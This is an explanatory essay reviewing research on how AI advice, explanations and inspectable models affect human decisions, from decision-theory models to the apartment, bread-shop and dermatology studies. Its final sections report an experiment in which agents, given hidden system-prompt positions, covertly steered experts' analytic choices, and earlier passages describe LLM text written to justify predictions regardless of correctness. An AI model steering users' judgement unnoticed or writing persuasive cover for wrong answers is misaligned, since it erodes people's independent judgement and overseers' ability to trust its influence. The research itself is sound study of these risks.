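Even someone who interprets good advice perfectly can make worse decisions after receiving it. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model. A person starts with probabilities for the possible states of the world, receives advice, and updates those probabilities correctly. Before acting, they can pay for more information, and they keep searching only while the expected improvement in the decision is worth the cost. The paper measures the result by the value of the final decision alone, because the person searching often bears the cost while the decision affects others.

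Let μ₀ be the person's starting probabilities, and let G(μ) be the expected value of their final decision if they start from probabilities μ and search as much as suits them. Advice y arrives with probability α(y) and moves their beliefs to μ(y). Advice improves decisions, or at least does no harm, when

Σ α(y) × G(μ(y)) ≥ G(μ₀), added up over all the possible pieces of advice.

Advice never makes decisions worse on average, for any kind of advice and any starting beliefs, exactly when G is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The updated beliefs must average out to the original ones, so if G is convex, the average value after advice can't be lower than the value before it. If G is not convex, some advice with only two possible messages will make decisions worse on average.

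A medical example with the same probabilities and payoffs as one in the paper shows how this happens. A patient has a 30% chance of a mild condition, a 60% chance of one that treatment makes worse, and a 10% chance of a severe one. Treatment is worth 1, −3 and 3 respectively, and doing nothing is worth 0. For simplicity, suppose a test that costs 0.5 identifies the condition with certainty.

Without advice, the doctor tests patients and treats the mild and severe cases, for an average benefit of 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. Now an AI system always tells the doctor correctly whether the condition is severe. If it is, the doctor treats it. If it isn't, the chance of the mild condition is 1/3, so testing would gain only 1/3 on average, too little to justify the test. The doctor sends these patients home, including everyone with the mild condition, whom treatment would have helped.

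| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the treatment decision | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Cost of testing | 0.5 | 0 |
| Value after the cost of testing | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The doctor is better off, but the patients are worse off. When Chen, Lin and Huang let the doctor buy partial information, at a price that depends on how much uncertainty it removes, the value of the decision falls less, from 0.364 to 0.300.

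With prices of this kind, advice can never lower the value of decisions when there are only two possible states, but it can if a test has a fixed price. Suppose a right diagnosis is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and a perfect test costs 0.2. A doctor who thinks a disease is 50% likely will buy the test. If advice moves the estimate to 10% or 90%, the doctor will skip the test and be wrong one time in ten.

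Making advice easier to interpret can cause the same harm. Suppose the doctor in the treatment example must spend effort worth 0.25 to understand the AI's output. Reading it would have a net value of 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05, less than the 0.1 from testing alone, so the doctor ignores the AI and tests. If a clearer display cuts the effort to 0.05, the net value of reading rises to 0.25, so the doctor reads the output and skips the test. The value of the treatment decision then falls from 0.6 to 0.3. An inspectable model could have this effect if it made the AI's advice easier to understand without making the missing facts easier to find.

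These results prove that such harm is possible, but they don't show that it is common. Perfect advice about all three conditions would restore the full 0.6. The harmful message in the example is also a bare one, so the result gives no general reason to prefer recommendations to models. The hospital could fix the problem by paying for the test. Chen, Lin and Huang recommend that audits of AI advice record follow-up tests and checks as well as final choices. The theory assumes the person already knows every option and every possible state, so it doesn't cover an authority that has never thought of the reserve contract.

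### Following advice for fear of blame

An official may see that a recommendation is wrong and follow it anyway. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who suffers an extra loss if they depart from advice and turn out to be wrong. The loss might come from an audit, a public backlash, or feeling worse about the mistake.

A judge is deciding whether to release a defendant who might commit a crime or fail to appear before trial. Detaining someone who would have done neither causes harm c₁, and releasing someone who does either causes harm c₂. The judge should release the defendant if the probability of either outcome is at most c₁ / (c₁ + c₂). If an algorithm recommends detention and the judge fears an extra personal loss Δ from a mistaken release, the threshold falls to c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

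With c₁ = 1, c₂ = 3 and Δ = 6, the threshold falls from 25% to 10%. Suppose the judge has questioned the defendant and, taking the algorithm's advice into account, puts the risk at 15%. The expected harm is 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 from release and 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 from detention, so the judge should release the defendant. But the judge's personal expected loss from release is 0.15 × (3 + 6) = 1.35, which is more than 0.85, so the judge orders detention. If the algorithm's advice contained no useful information, the judge would have done better without it.

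An inspectable model might help the judge justify a departure, but it doesn't remove the fear if the model still recommends a choice. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) suggest that the algorithm should sometimes give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. In their online hiring experiment, the algorithm that worked best was designed to influence people only where they were uncertain. People who used it did better than people without help and better than the best algorithm alone.

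Fear of blame can also push people away from AI. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) found that people associate more regret with relying on AI than with relying on human advice. Which way fear of blame pushes people probably depends on whether colleagues and superiors see following the AI as normal.

### What sceptics propose, and how defenders reply

Sceptics would put more effort into testing whether a system leads to good outcomes. The test has to include the system's users, since people can still make bad decisions when given good advice. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 studies that compared people, algorithms, and people with algorithms. People with algorithms did best in only 16 of the studies.

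Defenders of inspectable models reply that many important decisions can't be tested this way. A health authority may buy a pandemic stockpile once in a decade. One partial substitute, from *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026), is to check whether a recommendation still holds when someone adds reasonable detail to the situation or extends it. Even plentiful outcome data can mislead. The child-welfare model would pass a test against past records, but only someone who examined how it defines its target would find the mistake.

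Another proposal is that people should record their own judgement before they see the AI's, which preserves what they knew and gives them something to compare with the advice. A data scientist in the study by Ma and colleagues said they became more involved in the AI's output than in their own original thinking. But a first judgement can be wrong too, and *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites evidence that people give extra weight to bad AI estimates that match their initial errors. Defenders can adopt this proposal without giving up the model, since officials could list their options first and then compare them with the LLM's.

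Sceptics would also have a second AI system check the first, because it doesn't get tired or run out of time the way an official does. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI reviewers found errors that human reviewers had not raised, including code that ran smoothly but tested a model on simulated data instead of the real data. An AI reviewer can still check too little. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial summaries drafted by another AI, and the paper traced the errors the reviewer missed to low checking effort. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews in which it looked up a line that exposed one.

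Defenders point out that a second system needs the code to find errors in it, so this proposal is itself a reason to demand an inspectable model. The second system could also suggest missing options, though it may overlook the same ones as the first if both work from the same memo. Professionals found the most flaws on four of eight tasks when Virk and Liu showed them two alternatives for each step of an analysis. On three others, they did better with clearly separated steps and no alternatives, perhaps because the alternatives were too technical.

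Defenders of inspection want to make checking easier with tools that answer "what if" questions and point to the assumptions that matter most. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance when checking was worth the effort. *ComplLLM* (2026) found that people became more accurate when shown relevant information that the existing recommendation had not captured, but not when shown a strong model's predictions. For example, an official who learns that the advice doesn't account for a supplier's new offer has a good reason to override it.

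## Whether people who can see a model understand it better

Understanding a model can mean at least four things. An official with the two-option stockpile model might feel that they understand it. They might be able to predict how its output would change if the vaccine's price rose. They might notice its errors, such as the missing reserve contract. Or they might make a better decision with it than without it. Researchers have measured all four, sometimes using one as a proxy for another. But a display that improves one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

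### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports an early set of four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression, a model that adds a fixed amount to the price for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. The model used either two features or eight. Some people could see the amounts (a "clear" model), while others saw only the predicted price (a "black box"). With one exception, everyone saw the same predictions for the same apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how much of the model people could see.

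The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. After ten practice apartments, people with a model guessed what it would predict for each of twelve more, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The first ten were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model priced those two much too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms.

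People with the clear two-feature model were the best at predicting its output, but this didn't help them use it. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than they were, so on average they would have done better by copying its estimates. Yet they deviated from those estimates as much as people with the eight-feature black box did. On the strangest apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the model corrected its inflated price less than people who couldn't. Anyone with the clear model could have calculated that the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to that price.

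People who saw the clear eight-feature model were worse at predicting its output than any other group, including people who saw no amounts. That is a bad sign for decision models, which can easily have dozens of inputs.

People's confidence in a model was also a poor predictor of how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, people were more confident in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed both equally closely. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, found no such difference in confidence but otherwise had similar results.

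In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they heard about the model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves towards advice as a share of the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

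Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and ends at $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The weight was about the same for the clear two-feature model as for the eight-feature black box. But people with clear models corrected the big mistakes better than in the first two experiments, perhaps because they had looked at each apartment properly before the model's details could distract them.

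The fourth experiment supports that explanation. When a note pointed out that an apartment had an unusual layout, the disadvantage of the clear model nearly disappeared. Officials could copy the third experiment by writing down their own view before looking at a model. The fourth is harder to copy because whoever writes the note has to know what is unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew because they had picked the apartments to expose the model's weakness.

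### When people can see enough to argue

Seeing the model made people too slow to correct it in the apartment experiments, but people at the fashion company mentioned earlier seemed too quick to overrule a model they could follow. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment with employees who decide how many of each product to send to each store. For half of the decisions, they received advice from an algorithm they could understand, and for the other half, from one they couldn't. When employees felt highly uncertain, they were more likely to accept advice from the algorithm they couldn't understand, and they performed better with it.

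Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes the two algorithms at Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. The readable algorithm took a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. The other was a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays. Where the two performed about equally well, overruling the readable one led to more stockouts and lower revenue.

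DeStefano and colleagues drew two explanations from 31 interviews with 14 employees. The first is what they call "overconfident troubleshooting". When the readable algorithm gave surprising advice, employees made up a story about how its inputs had led there, decided that they knew better, and overruled it. They couldn't do this with the other algorithm because they couldn't see how it worked. The second is that employees knew respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the other algorithm, which reassured them.

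The colleagues' involvement makes the experiment hard to interpret. The two algorithms differed in how readable they were, what data they used, and who had helped build them. An employee who saw that a three-week average didn't account for a coming holiday had a good reason to overrule it. The results show that employees overruled the readable algorithm too often for the company's good, but not that hiding the three-week average would have helped.

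A laboratory study avoids this problem by keeping the algorithm the same and changing only the explanation. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, had 609 people run a simulated bread shop. Each day they ordered loaves before knowing how many customers would want. For 30 rounds, most received an AI tool's suggested order after making their own, and chose between the two. Only 52 of the 609 earned more than the AI did, and following its suggestions every time would have raised profits by about 10% on average.

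| What people received with the AI's advice | Rounds in which they followed it |
|---|---|
| General information about AI | 45.2% |
| Why the algorithm works as it does | 46.5% |
| How it reaches each suggestion, step by step | 39.9% |
| Both explanations | 35.7% |
| The AI's running profit beside their own | 48.2% |

People given both explanations followed the AI significantly less than people given only general information (p = 0.015). The evidence that the step-by-step explanation had this effect by itself is weaker (p = 0.074). Altintas and colleagues think watching the algorithm calculate led people to believe they could calculate a better order themselves. The employees at Tapestry seem to have believed something similar.

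People also followed the AI more often when demand was very unpredictable than when it was steady (48% of rounds against 38%), but reported less trust in it afterwards (3.8 out of 7 against 4.8). A health authority would therefore learn little about whether its staff rely too much on a model by asking how much they trust it.

Using the AI less counts as a failure here only because its advice was good. If the advice had been bad, the same explanation would have looked like a safeguard. The explanation also covered only how the AI adjusted its suggestions, and no player could see the range of demand the shop faced. A decision model of the shop would have to include a range, which players could compare with the sales so far, so it would give them much more to check.

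Even the layout of a model can change how much people rely on it. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant meets at least two of three conditions: a steady job, a clean repayment record and some savings. The bank could write this rule as a score, with one point per condition and approval at two or more points. It could also list the combinations that qualify, which are a job and a clean record, a job and savings, or a clean record and savings. Both forms give the same answer for every applicant.

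Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, gave people one model in two equivalent forms, a score and a list. People relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it. When the score used decimals instead of whole numbers, which made it look more complicated, people treated it much as they treated the list. The simplest-looking version therefore wasn't the safest. An LLM that writes a decision model also chooses how to lay it out, and that choice could affect how readily an official accepts the result, even if the numbers stay the same.

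Transparency made people less likely to correct a model's mistakes in one setting and more likely to reject good advice in two others. It doesn't consistently increase or decrease reliance, and it didn't help people tell good advice from bad in any of these studies.

### Feeling informed

Many studies of explanations simply ask people whether they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts of the kind data scientists use to explain a model's predictions, on subjects such as credit risk, bike rentals and faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart twice, once without text and once with text from the LLM GPT-5.6 Sol on how to read it. On a five-point scale, agreement with "I understand how the model works" was 3.61 without the text and 3.96 with it. Trust in the prediction was 3.76 without the text and 4.01 with it.

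Nobody was asked what a chart meant, so these ratings can't show whether anyone read one correctly. More trust is an improvement only if the predictions are reliable, and the text may have raised trust for reasons unrelated to the chart. The LLM was instructed to end by describing how the chart helps real users, including any accuracy improvements from the original research. For example, the text beside a heat map of a circuit board reported that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That might be a reason to trust heat maps in general, but it doesn't help anyone interpret this one.

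Truss and colleagues also estimated, from how the two ratings moved together, that the rise in felt understanding accounted for 0.24 of the 0.26-point rise in trust. People apparently trust a model more when they feel that they understand it. But the same people gave both ratings, moments apart, so the link could partly reflect a general good impression. The gains were largest among people who had seen the fewest such charts, who are probably also the least able to tell when the text is wrong.

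When researchers also measure performance, the two measures can give opposite results. In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 204 people 15 puzzles each. Some people got verbal logic puzzles, such as working out when someone could have gone to the park, and others got visual pattern puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, read an LLM's reasons for its answer, and could then change their own. The LLM's answer was wrong for 5 of the 15 puzzles. About half the participants read the reasons as text with headings and bullet points. The rest saw the same content as a graph, with a box for each statement and coloured lines for support and objection.

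On the word puzzles, people with the graph accepted the LLM's wrong answers 14 percentage points less often than people with the text, and replaced them with the right ones 13 points more often. The whole benefit came from the hard puzzles, where the differences were 20 and 18 points. Yet people found the graph harder work, less usable and less satisfying, and felt they had learned less. On the picture puzzles, people with the graph corrected the LLM's mistakes 23 points less often and rejected its right answers 19 points more often, but found the graph more satisfying, engaging and helpful.

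The graph may have helped with words and not with pictures because the two kinds of puzzle tended to produce different mistakes. Before the experiment, Wang and colleagues examined 60 sets of reasons for wrong answers. Half contained a wrong conclusion from sound evidence, mostly in the word puzzles, and 43% contained false or invented evidence, especially in the picture puzzles. A graph makes it easier to see that one box doesn't follow from another, but it doesn't help someone check whether a box describes the picture accurately. About a sixth of the sets left out a crucial constraint, the flaw most like the missing reserve contract.

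The benefits also depended on the reader. People who said they enjoy hard thinking rejected more wrong answers with the graph, but also more right ones. Some of their improvement therefore came from general suspicion rather than from being better at spotting errors.

If the result for word puzzles carries over to influence diagrams, officials might find a diagram of the stockpile decision more tiring than a page of prose but catch more faulty steps with it. An authority that picked the format officials said they preferred could easily pick the worse one. Wang and colleagues cite a similar split in earlier research on recommender systems, where people found graphs more usable and intuitive but sometimes understood more from text.

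### Explanations of an AI system's advice

Adding an LLM's commentary to a prediction may not change how well people use it. In *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), people predicted either whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw a prediction from a conventional AI model, which was right 76% of the time on income and 62% on reoffending. Some also saw GPT-4's analysis of how each fact about the person might have led to that prediction, either all at once or one fact at a time. Among 134 people on the income task and 150 on the reoffending task, neither version significantly changed how accurate people were, how often they accepted wrong predictions or how often they rejected right ones.

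GPT-4 had no access to the model's actual reasons. The researchers asked it to explain how the facts supported the prediction, and said in the prompt that the aim was to increase trust in AI advice. Commentary written to support a prediction, whether right or wrong, does little to help readers judge whether the prediction is right.

Li and colleagues then built an algorithm to choose which analyses each person saw. It estimates what the person would decide alone, combines this with the AI model's prediction to get a target answer, and selects the analyses most likely to move the person towards that target. In a second experiment, with 447 people on income and 397 on reoffending, people shown the chosen analyses were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong predictions than people shown analyses in random order. They also read fewer analyses, about three per case on the income task compared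 with about five in the random-order group.

People made better decisions because the algorithm steered them by showing them one side of the case, usually the right one. On the income task, 66% of the first analyses that people saw supported the AI model's prediction when the target matched it, compared with only 5% when the target differed. The accuracy figures are no evidence that people understood the AI model any better. Li and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to push a judge towards harsher treatment of a particular group.

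Explanations had a clearer effect, in both directions, in a study of skin diagnosis that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. The earlier preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), gives the full results. In the first part, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole, with and without an AI model that was right on 10 of the 12. Some saw only the model's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the important parts of the image, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by an LLM.

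| Help | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With LLM text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The LLM's text made people follow the AI more, whether the AI was right or wrong. The kinds of help did not differ significantly overall, but the extra harm from LLM text when the AI was wrong was statistically significant (p = 0.035). People gave more weight to LLM text that dermatologists had rated as poor than to poor explanations of the other kinds. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, and the text supported this wrong answer with the plausible observation that the two halves of the mole didn't match.

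The value of the text therefore depends on how accurate the AI is. If the AI is right with probability p, and the effects in the table stay the same, LLM text changes accuracy by 13.4p − 21.1(1 − p) points, and the bare prediction changes it by 8.6p − 14.6(1 − p). The two are equal when p is about 58%, and people do better with the text than with the bare prediction only when p is higher than that. The AI in the experiment was right 83% of the time, so the text would have looked useful on average even if nobody had understood anything.

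Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of a good decision. A simple accuracy score counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm equally. But a missed melanoma can kill someone, while a false alarm usually leads to a visit to the doctor. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles as harmless.

In the second part, 153 primary care physicians named the most likely diagnoses for photographs of a wide range of skin conditions. This task was much harder, and without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. AI raised this by 21.5 points. The prediction alone added 25.8 points and the prediction with LLM text added 17.7, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268). Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy.

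In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's explanation for the difference between the groups. A clinician checks the AI's text against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while someone without training uses the text to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the physicians' results are weaker evidence for it than they appear, because doctors who are right about one time in nine have very little accuracy to lose when a prediction is wrong.

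Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found more of them "deferential", meaning that they were right only on cases where the AI was right. That supports a role for expertise, although the measure has a similar weakness. On a task this hard, someone who ignores the AI but doesn't know the disease also misses the cases the AI got wrong, and so looks deferential.

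The LLM's text helped physicians judge when they were right, a benefit that their accuracy doesn't show. The correlation between their confidence and being right was 0.49 with the text, compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can refer those patients to a specialist. But seeing the AI's output before forming their own view made more physicians deferential, and the increase was largest with LLM text, at 19 points.

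The LLM in this study was GPT-4V, an old model, and the prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. A newer LLM might describe a mole more accurately, but it might also write a more persuasive justification for a wrong diagnosis if someone asks for one.

Specialists can benefit from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a mean balanced accuracy of 79.9% when an AI system gave them only its predictions and 82.7% when it also gave explanations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless cases that someone classifies correctly. With explanations, accuracy rose for 34 of the dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

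### Information without a recommendation

All of these studies start from a prediction or recommendation and add something to it. A system can also organise the facts and leave the conclusion to the user, as Zhang's flight-diversion tool did. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in emergency medicine. Under time pressure, 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians decided whether each injured child in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had no AI support in some cases, a summary of the important information in others, and both the summary and a recommendation in the rest. The researchers controlled the AI's output and made some of the recommendations wrong.

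Clinicians made more correct decisions with the summary and recommendation than with no support. The improvement with the summary alone was not statistically significant, but neither was the difference between the two kinds of support. With only 35 clinicians, the study was too small to show which was better. Neither kind slowed clinicians down.

The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when most clinicians had already formed a view, so it worked as a second opinion. Some valued this as a check on their thinking, while others felt the recommendations lacked nuance and might bias them. Clinicians used the summary as the case unfolded, to spot abnormal signs and test their own logic.

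No group received a recommendation without the summary, so the experiment doesn't show what the summary added. The summary also listed only selected facts about the patient, with no calculation that a clinician could follow from those facts to a treatment.

Doing well on a case with help is different from learning something that lasts. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment on nutrition choices in which people who received an AI system's explanations without its recommendations learned more than people without AI, but people who received a recommendation after making their own choice did not. For an authority that will face another stockpile decision in ten years, what its staff learn from this one could matter as much as whether they get it right.

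### The missing comparison

No published trial appears to have compared decision-makers who received a decision model built by an AI system with others who received only its recommendation. The evidence on whether the model would improve their understanding is therefore indirect. It comes from studies of other things, and some of their findings apply better than others.

The gap between feeling informed and being right probably also exists for decision models built by AI systems. Studies have found it with charts, graphs and written explanations, and there is no obvious reason why a spreadsheet or an influence diagram would be different. Officials' reports that they understood an LLM's model are weak evidence that they could predict its output for a different outbreak probability, and weaker evidence that they would notice a mistake in it. The apartment and skin studies both support the advice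 to form a view before looking at the AI's output, although in the skin study the order made no difference to final accuracy overall.

People may be worse at noticing mistakes in decision models than these studies suggest. Participants in the apartment experiments could see the clue, an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom, and in the skin study the clue was in the photograph. An official looking at the two-option stockpile model has no such clue that the reserve contract was left out, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that people are bad at noticing omissions.

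In other ways these experiments are unfair tests of decision models. People spent a few minutes at most on each apartment, order or photograph. A health authority may have weeks and several members of staff, so too much detail might be less of a problem. The apartment and bread-shop participants also couldn't change an assumption and see what followed, which is the main thing defenders of inspectable models want people to do. This might help someone notice a threshold they would miss when reading the same model on a page.

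The explanations in several of the studies also came from an LLM that hadn't made the predictions. It wrote them afterwards to justify the predictions, so a careful reader could find every flaw in an explanation and still not know what had gone wrong in the prediction. A decision model produces its own recommendations, so the cause of a bad one is somewhere in the model or in what it leaves out. But the clear apartment model also produced its own predictions, and people who could see its figure for bathrooms still corrected it less than people who couldn't.

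## Who makes the modelling choices when an AI agent does the work

The people in the apartment, bread-shop and skin studies had no part in building the models that advised them. An analyst who builds a decision model with an AI agent can read all the code, change any of it and ask the agent to justify it. The analyst also has training that many of those participants lacked, so ought to be harder to mislead. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) examines whether experts in this position still make the important decisions or defer to the agent.

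In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 analysts use Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running code, to study a dataset and recommend a policy. All the analysts had experience of causal inference, the use of statistics to estimate the effects of a programme or treatment. The analysis involved four choices, each between two defensible options, and for each choice a coin flip secretly set which option the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

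### Four choices about a farm programme

The analysts worked for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. They had to recommend whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it. According to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), about 40% of members had enrolled, and the board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3% to 4%. The board had not defined productivity.

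*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options. *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, from the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel, gives the rate of agreement for each choice.

| Choice | Options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% |
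| How to compare farms | Difference-in-differences, or adjusted levels | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% |

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in yields at other farms from the change at enrolled farms. If yields rose by 0.4 tonnes per hectare at enrolled farms and by 0.2 tonnes elsewhere, the estimated effect of the service is 0.2 tonnes per hectare. This method works if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the service. The other method compares yield levels between the two groups and adjusts for recorded differences between the farms. It works if the records include everything that affects both enrolment and yields. This is similar to the assumption that caseworkers could violate in the child-welfare example. An analyst can have good reasons to doubt either method's assumption.

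The choice of weights depends more on what the board cares about. Suppose nine small farms grow 100 tonnes each and one large farm grows 900. The service raises output by 5% at the small farms and does nothing for the large one. If every farm counts equally, the average gain is 4.5%. Weighted by production, it is 45 tonnes out of 1,800, or 2.5%. Both figures are correct, but the first, which is the gain to a typical member, is above the board's threshold, and the second, which is the gain in the total harvest, is below it.

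In the experiment, each of the four choices could move the estimate by several percentage points. An agent that influenced those choices could therefore change the recommendation without making an error that a reviewer would catch.

### How much the agents influenced the analysts

The agents got their positions from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the analysts could not see. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, each agent had to argue honestly, could not falsify data, and had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected that someone had set the agents' positions in advance.

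Each choice had two options, labelled A and B here. The agent's influence is the share of analysts who chose A when their agent favoured A, minus the share who chose A when it favoured B. Across the four choices, this came to 72 percentage points (p < 0.001). This is lower than the 86% agreement rate because some choices matched the agent's side by chance. If nobody went against the agent just to be contrary, about 72% of choices would have followed it whichever way the coin landed. Analysts would have made the other 28% the same way regardless, and half of those would have matched the agent's side, which gives 72 + 14 = 86.

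*Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, reports that analysts who stated a view before the agent did switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed. The 60% comes from a small number of cases, because the agent gave its view first in 77% of the 200 decisions. Analysts can therefore have spoken first in at most about 46, and the agent probably agreed with about half of those. The gap between 60% and 6% is still far too large to be due to chance.

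Many of the other analysts probably had no opinion yet when the agent spoke. In 39% of decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency of a first suggestion to pull later judgements towards it.

Expertise did not clearly reduce the AI agent's influence. A second article on the Chinese portal 凤凰网, *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference. An experiment with 50 people could easily miss a modest difference, but older research on anchoring found something similar. In a study described by The Transmitter, researchers gave real-estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The real-estate agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as students'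 valuations did. The students admitted that the listed price had influenced them, while most of the real-estate agents denied it.

The analysts' own accounts also didn't reliably show how much the agent had influenced them. They remembered most of their choices accurately, but when asked to justify them, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent in any answer. In the closing survey, 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, yet the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced those who credited it with the larger role.

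Agents in ordinary use may have less influence, because Herdağdelen and colleagues deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences to measure the effect. The analysts were also new to agriculture, and a farm economist with firm views about measuring yields might have been harder to sway. The experiment used only one task, with synthetic data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration matters little for an effect of 72 points, but it calls for more caution about the smaller effects on the final recommendation.

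### From the choices to the recommendation

The agents were also randomly assigned a side on the recommendation itself. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing it. The statistical evidence for this effect is much weaker. *Studio Anthropic*, from the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, explains that the main measure also includes a middle option, prolonging the programme. On that measure, p was 0.037 without adjusting for the analysts' characteristics and 0.069 in the main analysis, which did adjust for them. Both tests were one-sided, so they tested only for an effect in the expected direction. A two-sided test would roughly double both values, leaving both above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

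There is also no firm evidence that agents persuaded people to contradict their own results. The agent's side made analysts an estimated 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.110). By that stage, analysts had their estimate and a threshold to compare it with, so they could rely on more than the agent's opinion.

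But the agent had already influenced the estimate. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the agent's four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This result comes from at most 50 recommendations and needs repeating. If it holds up, anyone who checks only the last step could miss the agent's influence. For example, a board could see that the estimate was above 4%, agree that the recommendation followed from it, and never learn that another reasonable way of weighting farms would have put the estimate below 3%.

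### Faster work and fewer serious errors

Another 11 analysts did the same task without an AI agent. Half of them took longer than 90 minutes, while the median for the analysts with an agent was 65 minutes. Six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 with an agent.

These figures don't establish that the agent made people faster or more accurate, because the 11 people without one had chosen to work that way. They were less experienced on average, and less experienced analysts might be slower and make more mistakes with or without an agent. Chance is a smaller problem. With six errors among 11 people, the exact 95% confidence interval for the error rate is very wide, from about 23% to 83%, but even its lower end is well above the 6% among people with an agent. A larger study in which people still chose for themselves would narrow the interval but wouldn't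 remove the difference in experience. To measure the agent's benefit, researchers would have to assign agents at random.

The benefit may well be real, and an agent can provide it while also influencing judgement. For example, it can prevent a coding error and still decide how to weight the farms. If it does both, an organisation that counts only errors will see an improvement and miss the influence.

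### One dataset, many reasonable answers

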